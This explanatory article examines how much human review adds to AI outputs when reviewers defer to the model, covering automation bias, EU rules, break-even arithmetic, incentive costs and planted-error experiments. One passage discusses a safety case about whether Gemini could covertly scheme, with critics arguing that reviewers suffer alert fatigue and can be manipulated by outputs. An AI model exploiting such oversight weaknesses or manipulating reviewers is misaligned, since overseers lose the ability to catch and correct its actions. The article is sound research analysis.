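# Human review of AI outputs when people already defer to the model: how much it adds

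## What human review is and what deferring to the model means

Human review is a step in which a person can accept, change or reject an AI system's output before it takes effect. For example, a radiologist confirms or corrects a suggested reading of a scan, a programmer approves code that a model wrote, and a caseworker signs off on a benefits decision. Organisations add this step because models make mistakes and they want a person to be accountable for the result. Its value depends on how the reviewer responds to the model's answer.

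In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), an algorithm that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. An officer saw the rating but had the authority to decide, for instance, whether to charge the suspect or release them onto a rehabilitation programme. In practice, officers frequently followed the algorithm, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions.

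Officers usually agreed with HART, but that does not show that the review failed, because agreeing was correct whenever the rating was right. To measure what review added, one would compare the accuracy of the officers' decisions with the accuracy the police would have achieved by acting on the ratings alone. Review could have improved accuracy a lot, made no difference, or even reduced it, since an officer who rejects a correct rating makes the result worse.

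### Forms of review

The Durham officers had to approve every output before anything happened. Many AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as editing files or running code, similarly ask the user for permission as they go. This puts every error in front of a person, but reviewing everything takes attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users approve so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to them. Agents also produce plans, actions and results faster than anyone can meaningfully read them.

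Checking only the exceptions saves reviewers' attention for the cases that seem to need it. The EDPS gives the example of a system for welfare claims that passes a claim to a caseworker when income records conflict with the income the claimant declared. This needs routing, a rule for which outputs go to a person. The rule limits what review can catch, because an output that is wrong but looks ordinary never reaches the caseworker. The EDPS also warns that a system may register high uncertainty and still carry on if its designers gave it no way to hand the case over.

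Other organisations check a sample. If a reviewer reads one output in twenty, the other nineteen go out unchanged, so sampling corrects very little directly. It is mainly useful for estimating the error rate, and a bad result is a reason to hold back the batch or fix the system. A sample drawn after the outputs have taken effect is an audit, which can improve later decisions but not the ones in the sample. The EDPS regards oversight during operation as the most consequential kind because the operator can still step in before any harm occurs.

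A second reader is someone who checks an output that another person also checks. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires one when an organisation uses AI to identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though member states and the EU can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. How much the second reader adds depends on how independent the two readers are. Because both see the same machine output, they can miss the same error if they both rely on it.

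### Checking one's own work and checking someone else's

Someone who asks a model for a contract clause or a piece of code and then reads it over is checking work they helped to make. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users of chat systems and agents are now routinely supposed to oversee the tool while using it to pursue their own goals. These users have the advantage of knowing what the task was for, and they may have watched the output take shape. But they also want to be finished, and they may not have worked out an answer of their own to compare with the model's. They start deferring to the model while the work is being made, and by the time they check it, the model's approach may be the only one they have considered.

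In programming, for example, Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are sensible most of the time, but they replace the judgement that the check was meant to supply. In *Cognitive Surrender* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani describes the end result as the point where "there is nothing you feel is left to check".

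A reviewer who receives only the finished output, by contrast, did not choose the approach and could in principle form a view before reading the model's. But they don't know which approaches failed, exactly what the model was asked, or where it had little information. They defer mostly because of the source's standing. The EDPS observes that operators hesitate to intervene when the data are specialised and they feel less qualified than the system, or when they fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later turns out to be right. The Durham officer was this kind of reviewer, as is a senior lawyer who reads a memo that a junior colleague wrote with a model. The lawyer has an extra reason to approve the memo, because the colleague has apparently checked it already.

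### Deference, automation bias and cognitive surrender

Deference means accepting the model's answer in place of one's own judgement, whether or not the answer is right. The term is neutral, since deferring makes a reviewer more accurate when the model is better at the task. A reviewer who always deferred would be exactly as accurate as the model, so their review would add nothing.

Automation bias is the narrower tendency to follow a machine's advice against other available evidence, or to miss what the machine missed. Psychologists call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. A radiologist makes an error of commission by marking a healthy scan as suspicious because the software did, although the image shows nothing wrong, and an error of omission by overlooking a tumour because the software failed to mark it. Errors of omission are arguably harder to guard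 against in a review step, since there is nothing on the screen to disagree with.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. To psychology's familiar division between quick intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2), they add System 3, reasoning that takes place outside the head, in a machine. They then trace the routes a person can take from a question to an answer.

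In cognitive offloading, a person starts to reason, hands part of the task to a tool, and takes the result back into their own reasoning before answering. Using a calculator is the standard example. In cognitive surrender, the person glances at the problem, gets the AI's answer, and gives it as their own without deliberating. The difference is whether the person still judges the answer when it comes back, however much of the work the machine did. Someone who lets a model draft an entire report is still offloading if they then test its contents.

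Shaw and Nave also distinguish surrender from automation bias. They take automation bias to concern specific errors, while surrender is a broader habit of dependence that can produce right answers as well as wrong ones. They do not consider surrender inherently irrational, and write that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best policy.

Surrender is hard to identify because it happens in the reviewer's head, and most of the evidence consists of answers. A reviewer who studied a wrong output carefully and was fooled leaves the same record as one who never looked. Shaw and Nave rely on outward signs: accuracy that rises and falls with the AI's (as it did in their experiments), few overrides, short justifications, and confidence that stays high when the answer is wrong. The final result is equally wrong whichever reviewer let the error through, but the difference matters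 a great deal to anyone trying to fix the review, because a design that gets people to look will help only the reviewer who wasn't looking.

These worries are older than language models. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation". Its central irony, as Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, is that the more an automated system can do, the more the operator's skills and awareness of the situation decay, which leaves the operator least prepared to step in when it matters most. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how people make decisions with an automated aid, using simulated flight tasks in which the aid sometimes failed. The term automation bias comes from their work. A review step can suffer from both problems, because reviewers may lose the skill to find errors or may fail to look for errors they could find.

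### Who counts on review

Legislators have nevertheless given human review a large role. *Article 14* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems effectively. These include AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this is the only psychological bias the Act mentions and, to their knowledge, the first cognitive bias mentioned in any provision of EU law.

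Awareness is a modest requirement, and Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the Act places the duty on the right party. The Act requires the provider, which develops the system, to make awareness possible. But the bias occurs at the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and has motivational and organisational causes that the provider does not control. The deployer's own duty is to assign people with the necessary skills and competence.

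None of this applies yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for the uses listed above from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, National Law Review reports. For AI inside products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026. The technical standards that are supposed to explain how to comply are also late. By that October only one had appeared, which covers quality management.

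Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similar effects on a person, with some exceptions, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions*. Adding a person takes a decision outside the prohibition, which gives organisations a motive to add one in name only. Under EU guidelines from 2018 meant to prevent this, a person who routinely applies automatic profiles "without any actual influence on the result" does not count, as the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) quotes in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. Nobody has yet fully defined what does count, as *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) acknowledges.

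Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed to rework it, but the first compromise draft from the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop that change, according to the digital rights group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) shows that the governments agreed on their negotiating position on the wider reform only on 21 October 2026, so the existing rule still applies for now.

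AI companies also rely on human review, and mostly make the customer responsible for it. OpenAI's *Business terms* make the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating outputs for accuracy, including by human review where appropriate. Anthropic requires additional safeguards such as human oversight when its model Claude serves consumers in legal, financial or employment matters, but its *Usage policy update* exempts business-to-business uses. Chat system providers also warn ordinary users that the system can make mistakes and tell them to check important information. Mitchell and colleagues object that these companies give users almost none of the mechanisms they need to check outputs well.

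### The two baselines

The test in the 2018 guidelines is whether the reviewer has influence. A reviewer can meet it without improving decisions, for example by often overturning correct outputs. The EDPS sets a more demanding test, defining "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. Applying that test requires knowing how good the decisions would have been without the reviewer.

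This is the AI-alone baseline, the accuracy of the AI outputs if nobody reviewed them. The other common baseline is the unaided baseline, the accuracy of people who do the task without seeing any AI output. Accuracy with human review can be above one baseline and below the other. Suppose a bank's model is right about 900 of 1,000 loan applications, and staff working without it would be right about 800. With the model's answers, the staff get 880 right, because they fix 20 of the model's 100 mistakes but overturn 40 of its correct answers.

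| Who decides | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Staff without the model (unaided baseline) | 800 |
| Model without review (AI-alone baseline) | 900 |
| Staff reviewing the model's answers | 880 |

With staff reviewing the AI's outputs, the bank makes 80 more correct decisions than unaided staff would, but 20 fewer than the AI would alone. The comparison with unaided staff combines the effects of two changes, giving people a model and giving the model a reviewer. If the model is good, the total can improve even when the reviewer makes decisions worse, and a manager might well conclude that review is working. This comparison is the right one for deciding whether to bring in the AI, but it cannot show whether reviewing the AI's outputs is worthwhile. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, for instance, people with an optional assistant that was wrong about half the time averaged roughly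 51%, which beats the 46% of people without it but is about what the assistant would have scored alone.

The AI-alone baseline is often missing outside the laboratory because it requires both a record of the model's output before the reviewer changed it and knowledge of the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier expect the right answer to be difficult, if not impossible, to establish for many of the decisions that the AI Act covers. An employer, for example, never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done in the job. Researchers avoid this problem by choosing tasks with known answers or by using planted errors, which are wrong outputs they insert to count how many the reviewers find.

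## Calculating what a review step adds, and why the gain shrinks

In the bank example, review lowered accuracy from 90% to 88% because the model had given far more correct answers to spoil than mistakes to fix. Two rates describe any reviewer's effect on a set of outputs. The correction rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, which was 20 in 100 for the bank. The damage rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer makes wrong, which was 40 in 900, or about 4.4%.

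### The break-even point

Let p be the AI-alone baseline, c the correction rate and d the damage rate. A share 1 − p of the outputs is wrong, and the reviewer repairs a fraction c of it. A share p is right, and the reviewer spoils a fraction d of that. So the change in accuracy is:

gain from review = (1 − p)c − pd

For the bank, the change in accuracy is 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.044, a loss of about two percentage points. Review improves accuracy only when the model's own accuracy, p, is below c/(c + d). For the bank's staff that threshold is about 82%, so their review would have improved on a model that was right 70% of the time, but it lowers accuracy with the bank's model, which is right 90% of the time.

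Equivalently, c must be more than p/(1 − p) times as large as d. The correction rate has to be more than nine times the damage rate at 90% accuracy, and more than 99 times at 99%. If a reviewer corrects half the errors of a 99% accurate model, review improves accuracy only if they spoil fewer than about one in 200 of its right outputs. The reviewer doesn't have to be more accurate than the model overall, but does have to be very selective about when to overrule it.

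The formula counts every mistake equally, which is often wrong. A bank may lose far more from a bad loan than from turning away a good customer. If each mistake that review removes costs k times as much as each mistake it introduces, the break-even point rises to kc/(kc + d). With k at 10, review by the bank's staff would be worthwhile until the model reached about 98% accuracy. This applies only if the model's mistakes are the expensive kind. Reviewers can also add expensive mistakes, for example by overruling a correct refusal and approving a bad loan.

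### Trying the formula on measured override rates

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted an AI assistant while solving reasoning problems overrode 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. Each problem had one correct number, so anyone who overrode a right answer gave a wrong one, which makes 7.3% the damage rate. The correction rate is at most 20.2%, because some people replaced a wrong answer with a different wrong one.

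At those rates, the break-even accuracy is 0.202/(0.202 + 0.073), or about 73%. If a model was right half the time, these reviewers would raise its accuracy by about six points. If it was right 90% of the time, they would lower its accuracy to about 85.5%, because in every hundred answers they would fix two of its ten mistakes and spoil six or seven of its 90 right answers.

In the third experiment, one group earned a small bonus for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They overrode 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers and 7.8% of its right ones. A comparison group with no bonus or feedback overrode 20.0% and 12.4%.

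| Group in Shaw and Nave | Correction rate (at most) | Damage rate | Break-even accuracy | What a 90% accurate model would fall to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 73% | 85.5% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 62% | 80.8% |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 84% | 87.2% |

Even the motivated group would make a 90% accurate model worse. Their real correction rate was 37.1%, lower than the table shows, because they replaced about 5% of the model's wrong answers with other wrong answers. That lowers their break-even point to about 83%.

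These calculations illustrate the formula. They do not predict how people would treat a model that is right 90% of the time, because the assistant in the experiments was wrong about half the time. People would probably override a better assistant less often, which would lower both the damage rate and the correction rate.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research on diagnostic automation as finding that people depend more on automation as it gets more reliable, but by less than the extra reliability warrants. So the damage rate probably falls too slowly. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests this may be because people responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, and feel that approving everything is wrong even where it would give the best results. For the correction rate, *Effects of machine learning errors on human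 decision-making* describes an experiment in which a mock model drew boxes around letters in an image. As the boxes became more accurate, participants did better overall, but they were also more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter.

As the model improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to correct. If the reviewer also corrects a smaller share of them, the gain from review shrinks further.

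### Rare errors

Signal detection theory describes how people decide whether something they are watching for is present. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. Suppose every output looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some right ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer's sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. Their threshold is how suspicious an output has to look before they reject it.

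Sensitivity reflects the reviewer's skill, and the threshold reflects their caution. A researcher can calculate both from the hit rate H (the share of wrong outputs the reviewer rejects) and the false-alarm rate FA (the share of right outputs they reject). *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) writes sensitivity as Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA), where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve.

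Suppose a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2, which is fairly good, checks 1,000 outputs, 20 of which contain errors. With a neutral threshold, halfway between the two averages, the reviewer catches about 17 of the 20 errors but rejects about 156 correct outputs. If the reviewer is equally skilled but uses a stricter threshold, demanding more evidence before rejecting anything, they catch 10 errors and reject about 22 correct outputs.

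When the output is a yes or a no, rejecting it means choosing the other answer, so a hit corrects an error and a false alarm introduces one. The model alone gets 980 right, but review lowers that to 841 with the neutral threshold and 968 with the stricter one. To do better than the model, the reviewer needs an even stricter threshold. The table shows the threshold that gives the highest accuracy for the same reviewer at three error rates.

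| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors the reviewer catches | Right outputs the reviewer rejects | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% | 34 points |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% | 3 points |
| 2% | 17% | 0.2% | 0.2 points |

At a 2% error rate, this reviewer is most accurate when they let five in six errors through, even if they are neither lazy nor biased. The threshold for rejecting an output should be lower if missing an error is worse than rejecting a good output. If it is ten times as bad, a reviewer using the best threshold catches about 12 of the 20 errors and rejects about 36 right outputs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* treats over-reliance as setting the threshold too high for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as setting it too low. It also points out that a test that scores only the errors people catch rewards suspicion, because someone who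 rejected everything would get full marks.

Rejecting an output does less harm when the reviewer can investigate it further. A programmer who suspects a bug can run a test before changing anything, so the 156 false alarms take time but do no damage. But that is a lot of time to spend on 17 errors, and a reviewer who keeps finding nothing wrong has good reason to require stronger grounds for suspicion before investigating.

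People do behave this way when they search for rare things. Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find targets in images and varied how often a target was present. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too, and it has been hard to reduce, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In cancer screening and baggage checks, targets appear in well under 1% of cases, as Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

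*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average, even though they had done practice rounds and knew the proportion. As cancerous cells became rarer, the students missed more of them but raised fewer false alarms. Inattention would have increased both kinds of mistake, so the better explanation is that the students required stronger evidence before calling a cell cancerous.

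In most of this research, people search images themselves, with no AI output to accept or reject. Reviewers who see the model's answer may do worse, because they have a reason to stop looking, or better, because it can help them see where to look. The arithmetic still applies, because it holds for any imperfect judge of rare errors, whatever the errors are.

### Errors that the reviewer shares with the model

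The signal-detection example assumed that wrong outputs look more suspicious to the reviewer than right ones. That assumption fails for errors the reviewer would have made too. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a reviewer working alone would get 200 wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the reviewer would also get about 20 of the model's 100 wrong, which leaves 80 that they could correct. If the same cases are hard for both, the reviewer might get 70 of them wrong, which leaves 30. The reviewer's unaided accuracy is 80% either way, so it predicts their correction rate poorly.

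A reviewer who sees only what the model saw is likely to make some of the same mistakes, because a misleading scan or an incomplete file can mislead both. Shaw and Nave built an extreme case into their experiments, in which the assistant's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give by intuition. Many participants would have made the same mistake without any AI, so they had no reason to doubt the assistant's answer.

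Reviewers can also overestimate how much agreement with the model tells them. Alex Moehring, an economist at Purdue University, and collaborators studied radiologists who used an AI diagnostic tool. According to Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the radiologists counted the same evidence twice because they didn't account for how often they and the tool were using the same information. Moehring suggests that a slightly less accurate tool trained on information the radiologist doesn't have could be more useful than the most accurate one.

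Adding reviewers does not solve this if they are all inclined to make the same mistake. Epping and colleagues randomly drew seven students' judgements of each blood cell and went with the majority. For most mixes of cells, the majority made fewer mistakes than the average student. But when 10% of the cells were cancerous, the majority missed more cancerous cells than the average student, and larger groups did worse than smaller ones. If each person has a 40% chance of catching an error, a majority of three will catch it only 35% of the time, because two of the three have to notice it. An organisation could instead let any one reviewer block an output. That would catch more errors, but any reviewer's false alarm would also block an output.

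As models improve, shared errors probably make up a larger proportion of their remaining mistakes. Developers can most easily find and fix the mistakes that people notice, so more of those that remain will be ones that people overlook.

### The price of effort

Careful checking takes effort, and a reviewer finds fewer errors as the AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who study business operations at the Wharton School, have modelled how this affects the pay needed to keep a supervisor vigilant. According to Wharton's summary, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, that pay rises sharply in their model as the AI gets more reliable, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

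Suppose an employer pays a bonus for each correct output. A proper check catches 80% of errors and takes effort that the reviewer values at 50 cents. If 10% of outputs are wrong, checking raises the chance of a correct output by eight percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $6.25 to make checking worthwhile for the reviewer. If 1% are wrong, checking adds 0.8 points and the bonus must be at least $62.50. At 0.1%, it must be at least $625, and the employer would pay almost all of these bonuses for outputs that were already correct before review.

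Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises in proportion to observed accuracy, the expected pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as one divided by the AI's error rate. Checking a random sample of the reviewer's work does not solve this, because the sample will mostly contain outputs that the AI got right. The cost may grow more slowly under more complicated schemes, such as a large bonus for a flawless batch. For a risk-neutral reviewer, the minimum they prove for such schemes grows only with the logarithm of one over the error rate, but it still grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. They propose planting errors, so that the employer controls how often a reviewer who checks will find one.

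The model's simplifications about people could make review look either less or more useful than it is. Its reviewers care only about pay and effort, whereas a nurse or an engineer might check carefully out of professional pride or fear of being blamed. Wharton maintains that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when the AI rarely fails, which is plausible but needs to be tested in experiments. The model also assumes that reviewers sometimes correct a wrong output but never spoil a right one. If they sometimes did, an employer could pay for more careful review and get worse results.

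If oversight costs this much, a firm may reasonably decide against it. In Bastani and Cachon's analysis, the firm then has three options, even where a person and an AI working together would produce the best outcome. It can delay adopting the AI, use the AI without effective review and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The bonus in Shaw and Nave's third experiment is consistent with this analysis, because the assistant was wrong half the time and checking was often worthwhile. With a 5% error rate, the same bonus would have given people about a tenth of the incentive to check.

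Better incentives would not keep the correction rate up either, because checking less is partly the right response to a better model. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), by the independent researcher Lijo, models checking as a search. In one example, a reviewer who keeps looking finds an existing error after five minutes on average. Repairing it takes ten minutes, while an error that gets through takes ten hours to sort out later. To minimise the total time, the reviewer should check for about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts are wrong, which catches 92% of the errors, and for about four minutes if 2% are wrong, which catches 58%. Below an error rate of 0.85%, the reviewer should not check at all.

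In that example, 0.85% of the drafts go out with an error whether the model is wrong 10% of the time or 2%. The better model only saves the reviewer time. The exact match depends on Lijo's assumption about how quickly people find errors, and with other assumptions the final error rate drifts up or down. Still, a better model may not lead to better final work, because reviewers may respond by spending less time on review.

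Lijo's ideal reviewer also treats all ten hours lost to an error as their own loss, but real reviewers seldom bear the whole loss. If the reviewer bears only one of the ten hours, the error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile for them rises from 0.85% to 10%. They would accept output unchecked from a model that is wrong one time in twelve. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this conflict. Giving the worker an AI cannot leave the institution worse off if both place the same value on success, failure and effort. If their values differ, the worker's preferred amount of checking can lower the quality of what the institution gets.

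### Less time for each output

AI systems also increase the amount of work to review. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) states the limit as an inequality: the number of outputs multiplied by the review time each one needs must not exceed the time reviewers have. Beyond that limit, some outputs get no review or all of them get less.

Lijo's search example shows how quickly this can go wrong. A reviewer has 40 hours a week, the model is wrong 5% of the time, and each error takes an average of five minutes to find.

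| Outputs a week | Minutes for each | Errors among them | Share caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 10 | 12 | 86% | about 2 |
| 480 | 5 | 24 | 63% | about 9 |
| 1,200 | 2 | 60 | 33% | about 40 |

Five times as many outputs produce about 25 times as many missed errors, because there are more errors and the reviewer catches a smaller share of them. A more accurate model would help only if its error rate fell faster than the volume grew. If the error rate halves while the volume triples, the number of errors rises by half, even before review gets worse.

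Patent offices offer some evidence that reviewers become more lenient when they have less time. Examiners get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. Research cited by Naito found that they then search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are less likely to be valid. AI may be adding to the time pressure. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

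If the amount of review work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years. Naito's argument applies to places that have to accept whatever people send them, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. A hospital that uses AI to read its own patients' scans can predict its caseload, so it may be able to keep up. Companies that use AI agents internally are an intermediate case, because they could limit how much the agents produce but usually bought them to produce more. Nobody has yet calibrated the inequality, which Naito presents as a hypothesis, so its direction is more trustworthy than any particular date.

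### Review as the last safeguard

A low correction rate matters most when nothing after the reviewer can catch the error. Suppose 5% of a model's outputs are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors leaves 1% of outputs wrong, and one who catches 20% leaves 4%. If an automatic test then caught 90% of the remaining errors, the final figures would be 0.1% and 0.4%. Without the test, an organisation that planned for the first reviewer but got the second has errors in 4% of its outputs instead of the 1% it prepared for. It may also have skipped other precautions because it expected the reviewer to catch the errors.

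This became a point of dispute over a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The company argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Part of the argument was that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled human employees from doing severe harm. A model under similar oversight would therefore need to be as good as the best humans at hiding its actions, and tests suggested that Gemini was not.

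*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) objects that the company did not specify what the oversight would consist of. It also argues that the comparison with employees is weak because AI systems act faster and on a larger scale, their failures are more likely to be correlated, and they may produce more than people can review. People who review the outputs are prone to automation bias, time pressure and alert fatigue, in which they stop responding to warnings because they get so many. The outputs may also manipulate them.

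Barrett and colleagues add two cases in which faulty changes got through a company's ordinary controls even though nobody was hiding anything. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

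The outside team did not measure how well anyone at Google DeepMind reviews AI outputs, so these objections rest on argument rather than data. The team also could not tell whether the company had relied on the safety case when it decided to deploy the model. But the company claimed that oversight would work, so it needed the evidence. An estimate of the reviewers' correction rate, for the kind and volume of output they would actually face, would have answered much of the objection.

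### When deferring is rational

A reviewer who defers to a better model is often doing the sensible thing, even though the discussion so far treats a falling correction rate as a loss. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 98% of the time, while the reviewer would be right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 cases they will disagree 212 times, and the model will be right in 196 of those. A reviewer who always followed their own judgement would fix 16 errors and create 196. In-Mind makes the same case, citing research in which people working with an AI more accurate than themselves often do worse than the AI would have done alone.

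So deferring can be the most accurate policy, even though the review then adds nothing. But it is a mistake to count that review as a safeguard. An organisation whose model is wrong 2% of the time might assume that its reviewers catch 80% of the errors, leaving only 0.4% of outputs wrong. If the reviewers defer because the model is so accurate, 2% of outputs will still be wrong. The organisation has counted the model's accuracy twice, once in the error rate and again as a reason to trust the reviewers.

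Deferring is also rational only for someone who knows how good the model is at the task. In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile when fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To establish with 95% confidence that the error rate is that low, someone has to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. A public benchmark score can't replace this check because the benchmark's drafts will be different.

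In Lijo's example, trusting a model too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. If the model's error rate is above 8.5%, a reviewer who believes it is ten times more reliable than it is wastes about 34 minutes per draft when missed errors are counted, while one who believes it is ten times less reliable than it is wastes about seven. But the over-trusting reviewer's own part of the work takes about 12 minutes less, so a manager who measures only speed will reward that reviewer over the one who wastes less time overall.

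Overall accuracy can also hide large differences between tasks. A model that is right 98% of the time overall may be right only 70% of the time on some unusual kind of case, where the reviewer's judgement could be better. In Wharton's account, Cachon argues that knowing which tasks to leave to the AI is a separate skill from checking or fixing its work. A radiologist might accept the software's reading for conditions it handles well and look closely at the rest. That radiologist defers most of the time but still adds something, because they have a reason for choosing which readings to check closely.

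Where reviewers have no such reason, an organisation may still want a person to approve each output for accountability, but that does not make the outputs more accurate. The organisation should report the model's own error rate as the error rate of the whole process. If that rate is too high, it should look for protection that doesn't depend on the reviewer noticing errors, such as automatic tests, limits on what the system may do, or a way to reverse its decisions.

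## Experiments in which members of the public check AI answers

Shaw and Nave measured how often people notice an AI's errors by planting errors in its answers. Their three experiments included 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, each of which was one person answering one question. They used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In a famous puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

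A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants could question it as much as they liked or ignore it, and then typed their own answer.

### Following a chatbot that is often wrong

The first experiment involved 359 people in a university laboratory. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People who had it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. These averages include the nearly half of puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. When they did open it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

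The 79.8% overstates the harm, because many people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. The wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles, but people consulted the chatbot on only 52.8% of them. If it had no effect on the rest, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points where people did consult it. As a rough estimate, then, of every 100 people who got a wrong answer from the chatbot, about 80 followed it, but only about 27 of them would otherwise have been right. In a review step, the error gets through in all 80 cases, but about 53 of those people would not have done better by paying less attention to the chatbot.

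People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77.0% on average compared with 65.3% for people without it, although about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. Those who happened to get more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked about confidence after every puzzle and found it was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Still, a confidence rating 10 points higher went with 22% better odds of being correct.

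Across all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer followed it 73.2% of the time, corrected it 19.7% of the time, and replaced it with another wrong answer 7.1% of the time. Shaw and Nave count the first outcome as cognitive surrender and call the last a failed override. The 73.2% is an upper limit on surrender, because it includes anyone who worked through the puzzle and made the same mistake as the chatbot.

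### When people could say they didn't know

A reviewer who is unsure can often do something more useful than accept or reject an output, such as passing it to someone who knows more. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured whether people would decline to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

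In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask an AI declined 6%. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2%.

That drop does not show how much harm a typical assistant does, because the researchers set out to make the advice wrong. They asked about details that people seldom write about online, and used Step 3.5 Flash, which got the questions wrong almost every time. They say they chose it for that unreliability, though they also mention that it was easy to build into the survey. They also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others.

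The fifth experiment most resembles a review step because the AI's answer appeared next to every question, whether or not the participant wanted it. The table shows the results for participants with no money at stake.

| | Right | Declined to answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 27% | 35% | 38% |
| With a wrong AI answer on screen | 7% | 1% | 92% |

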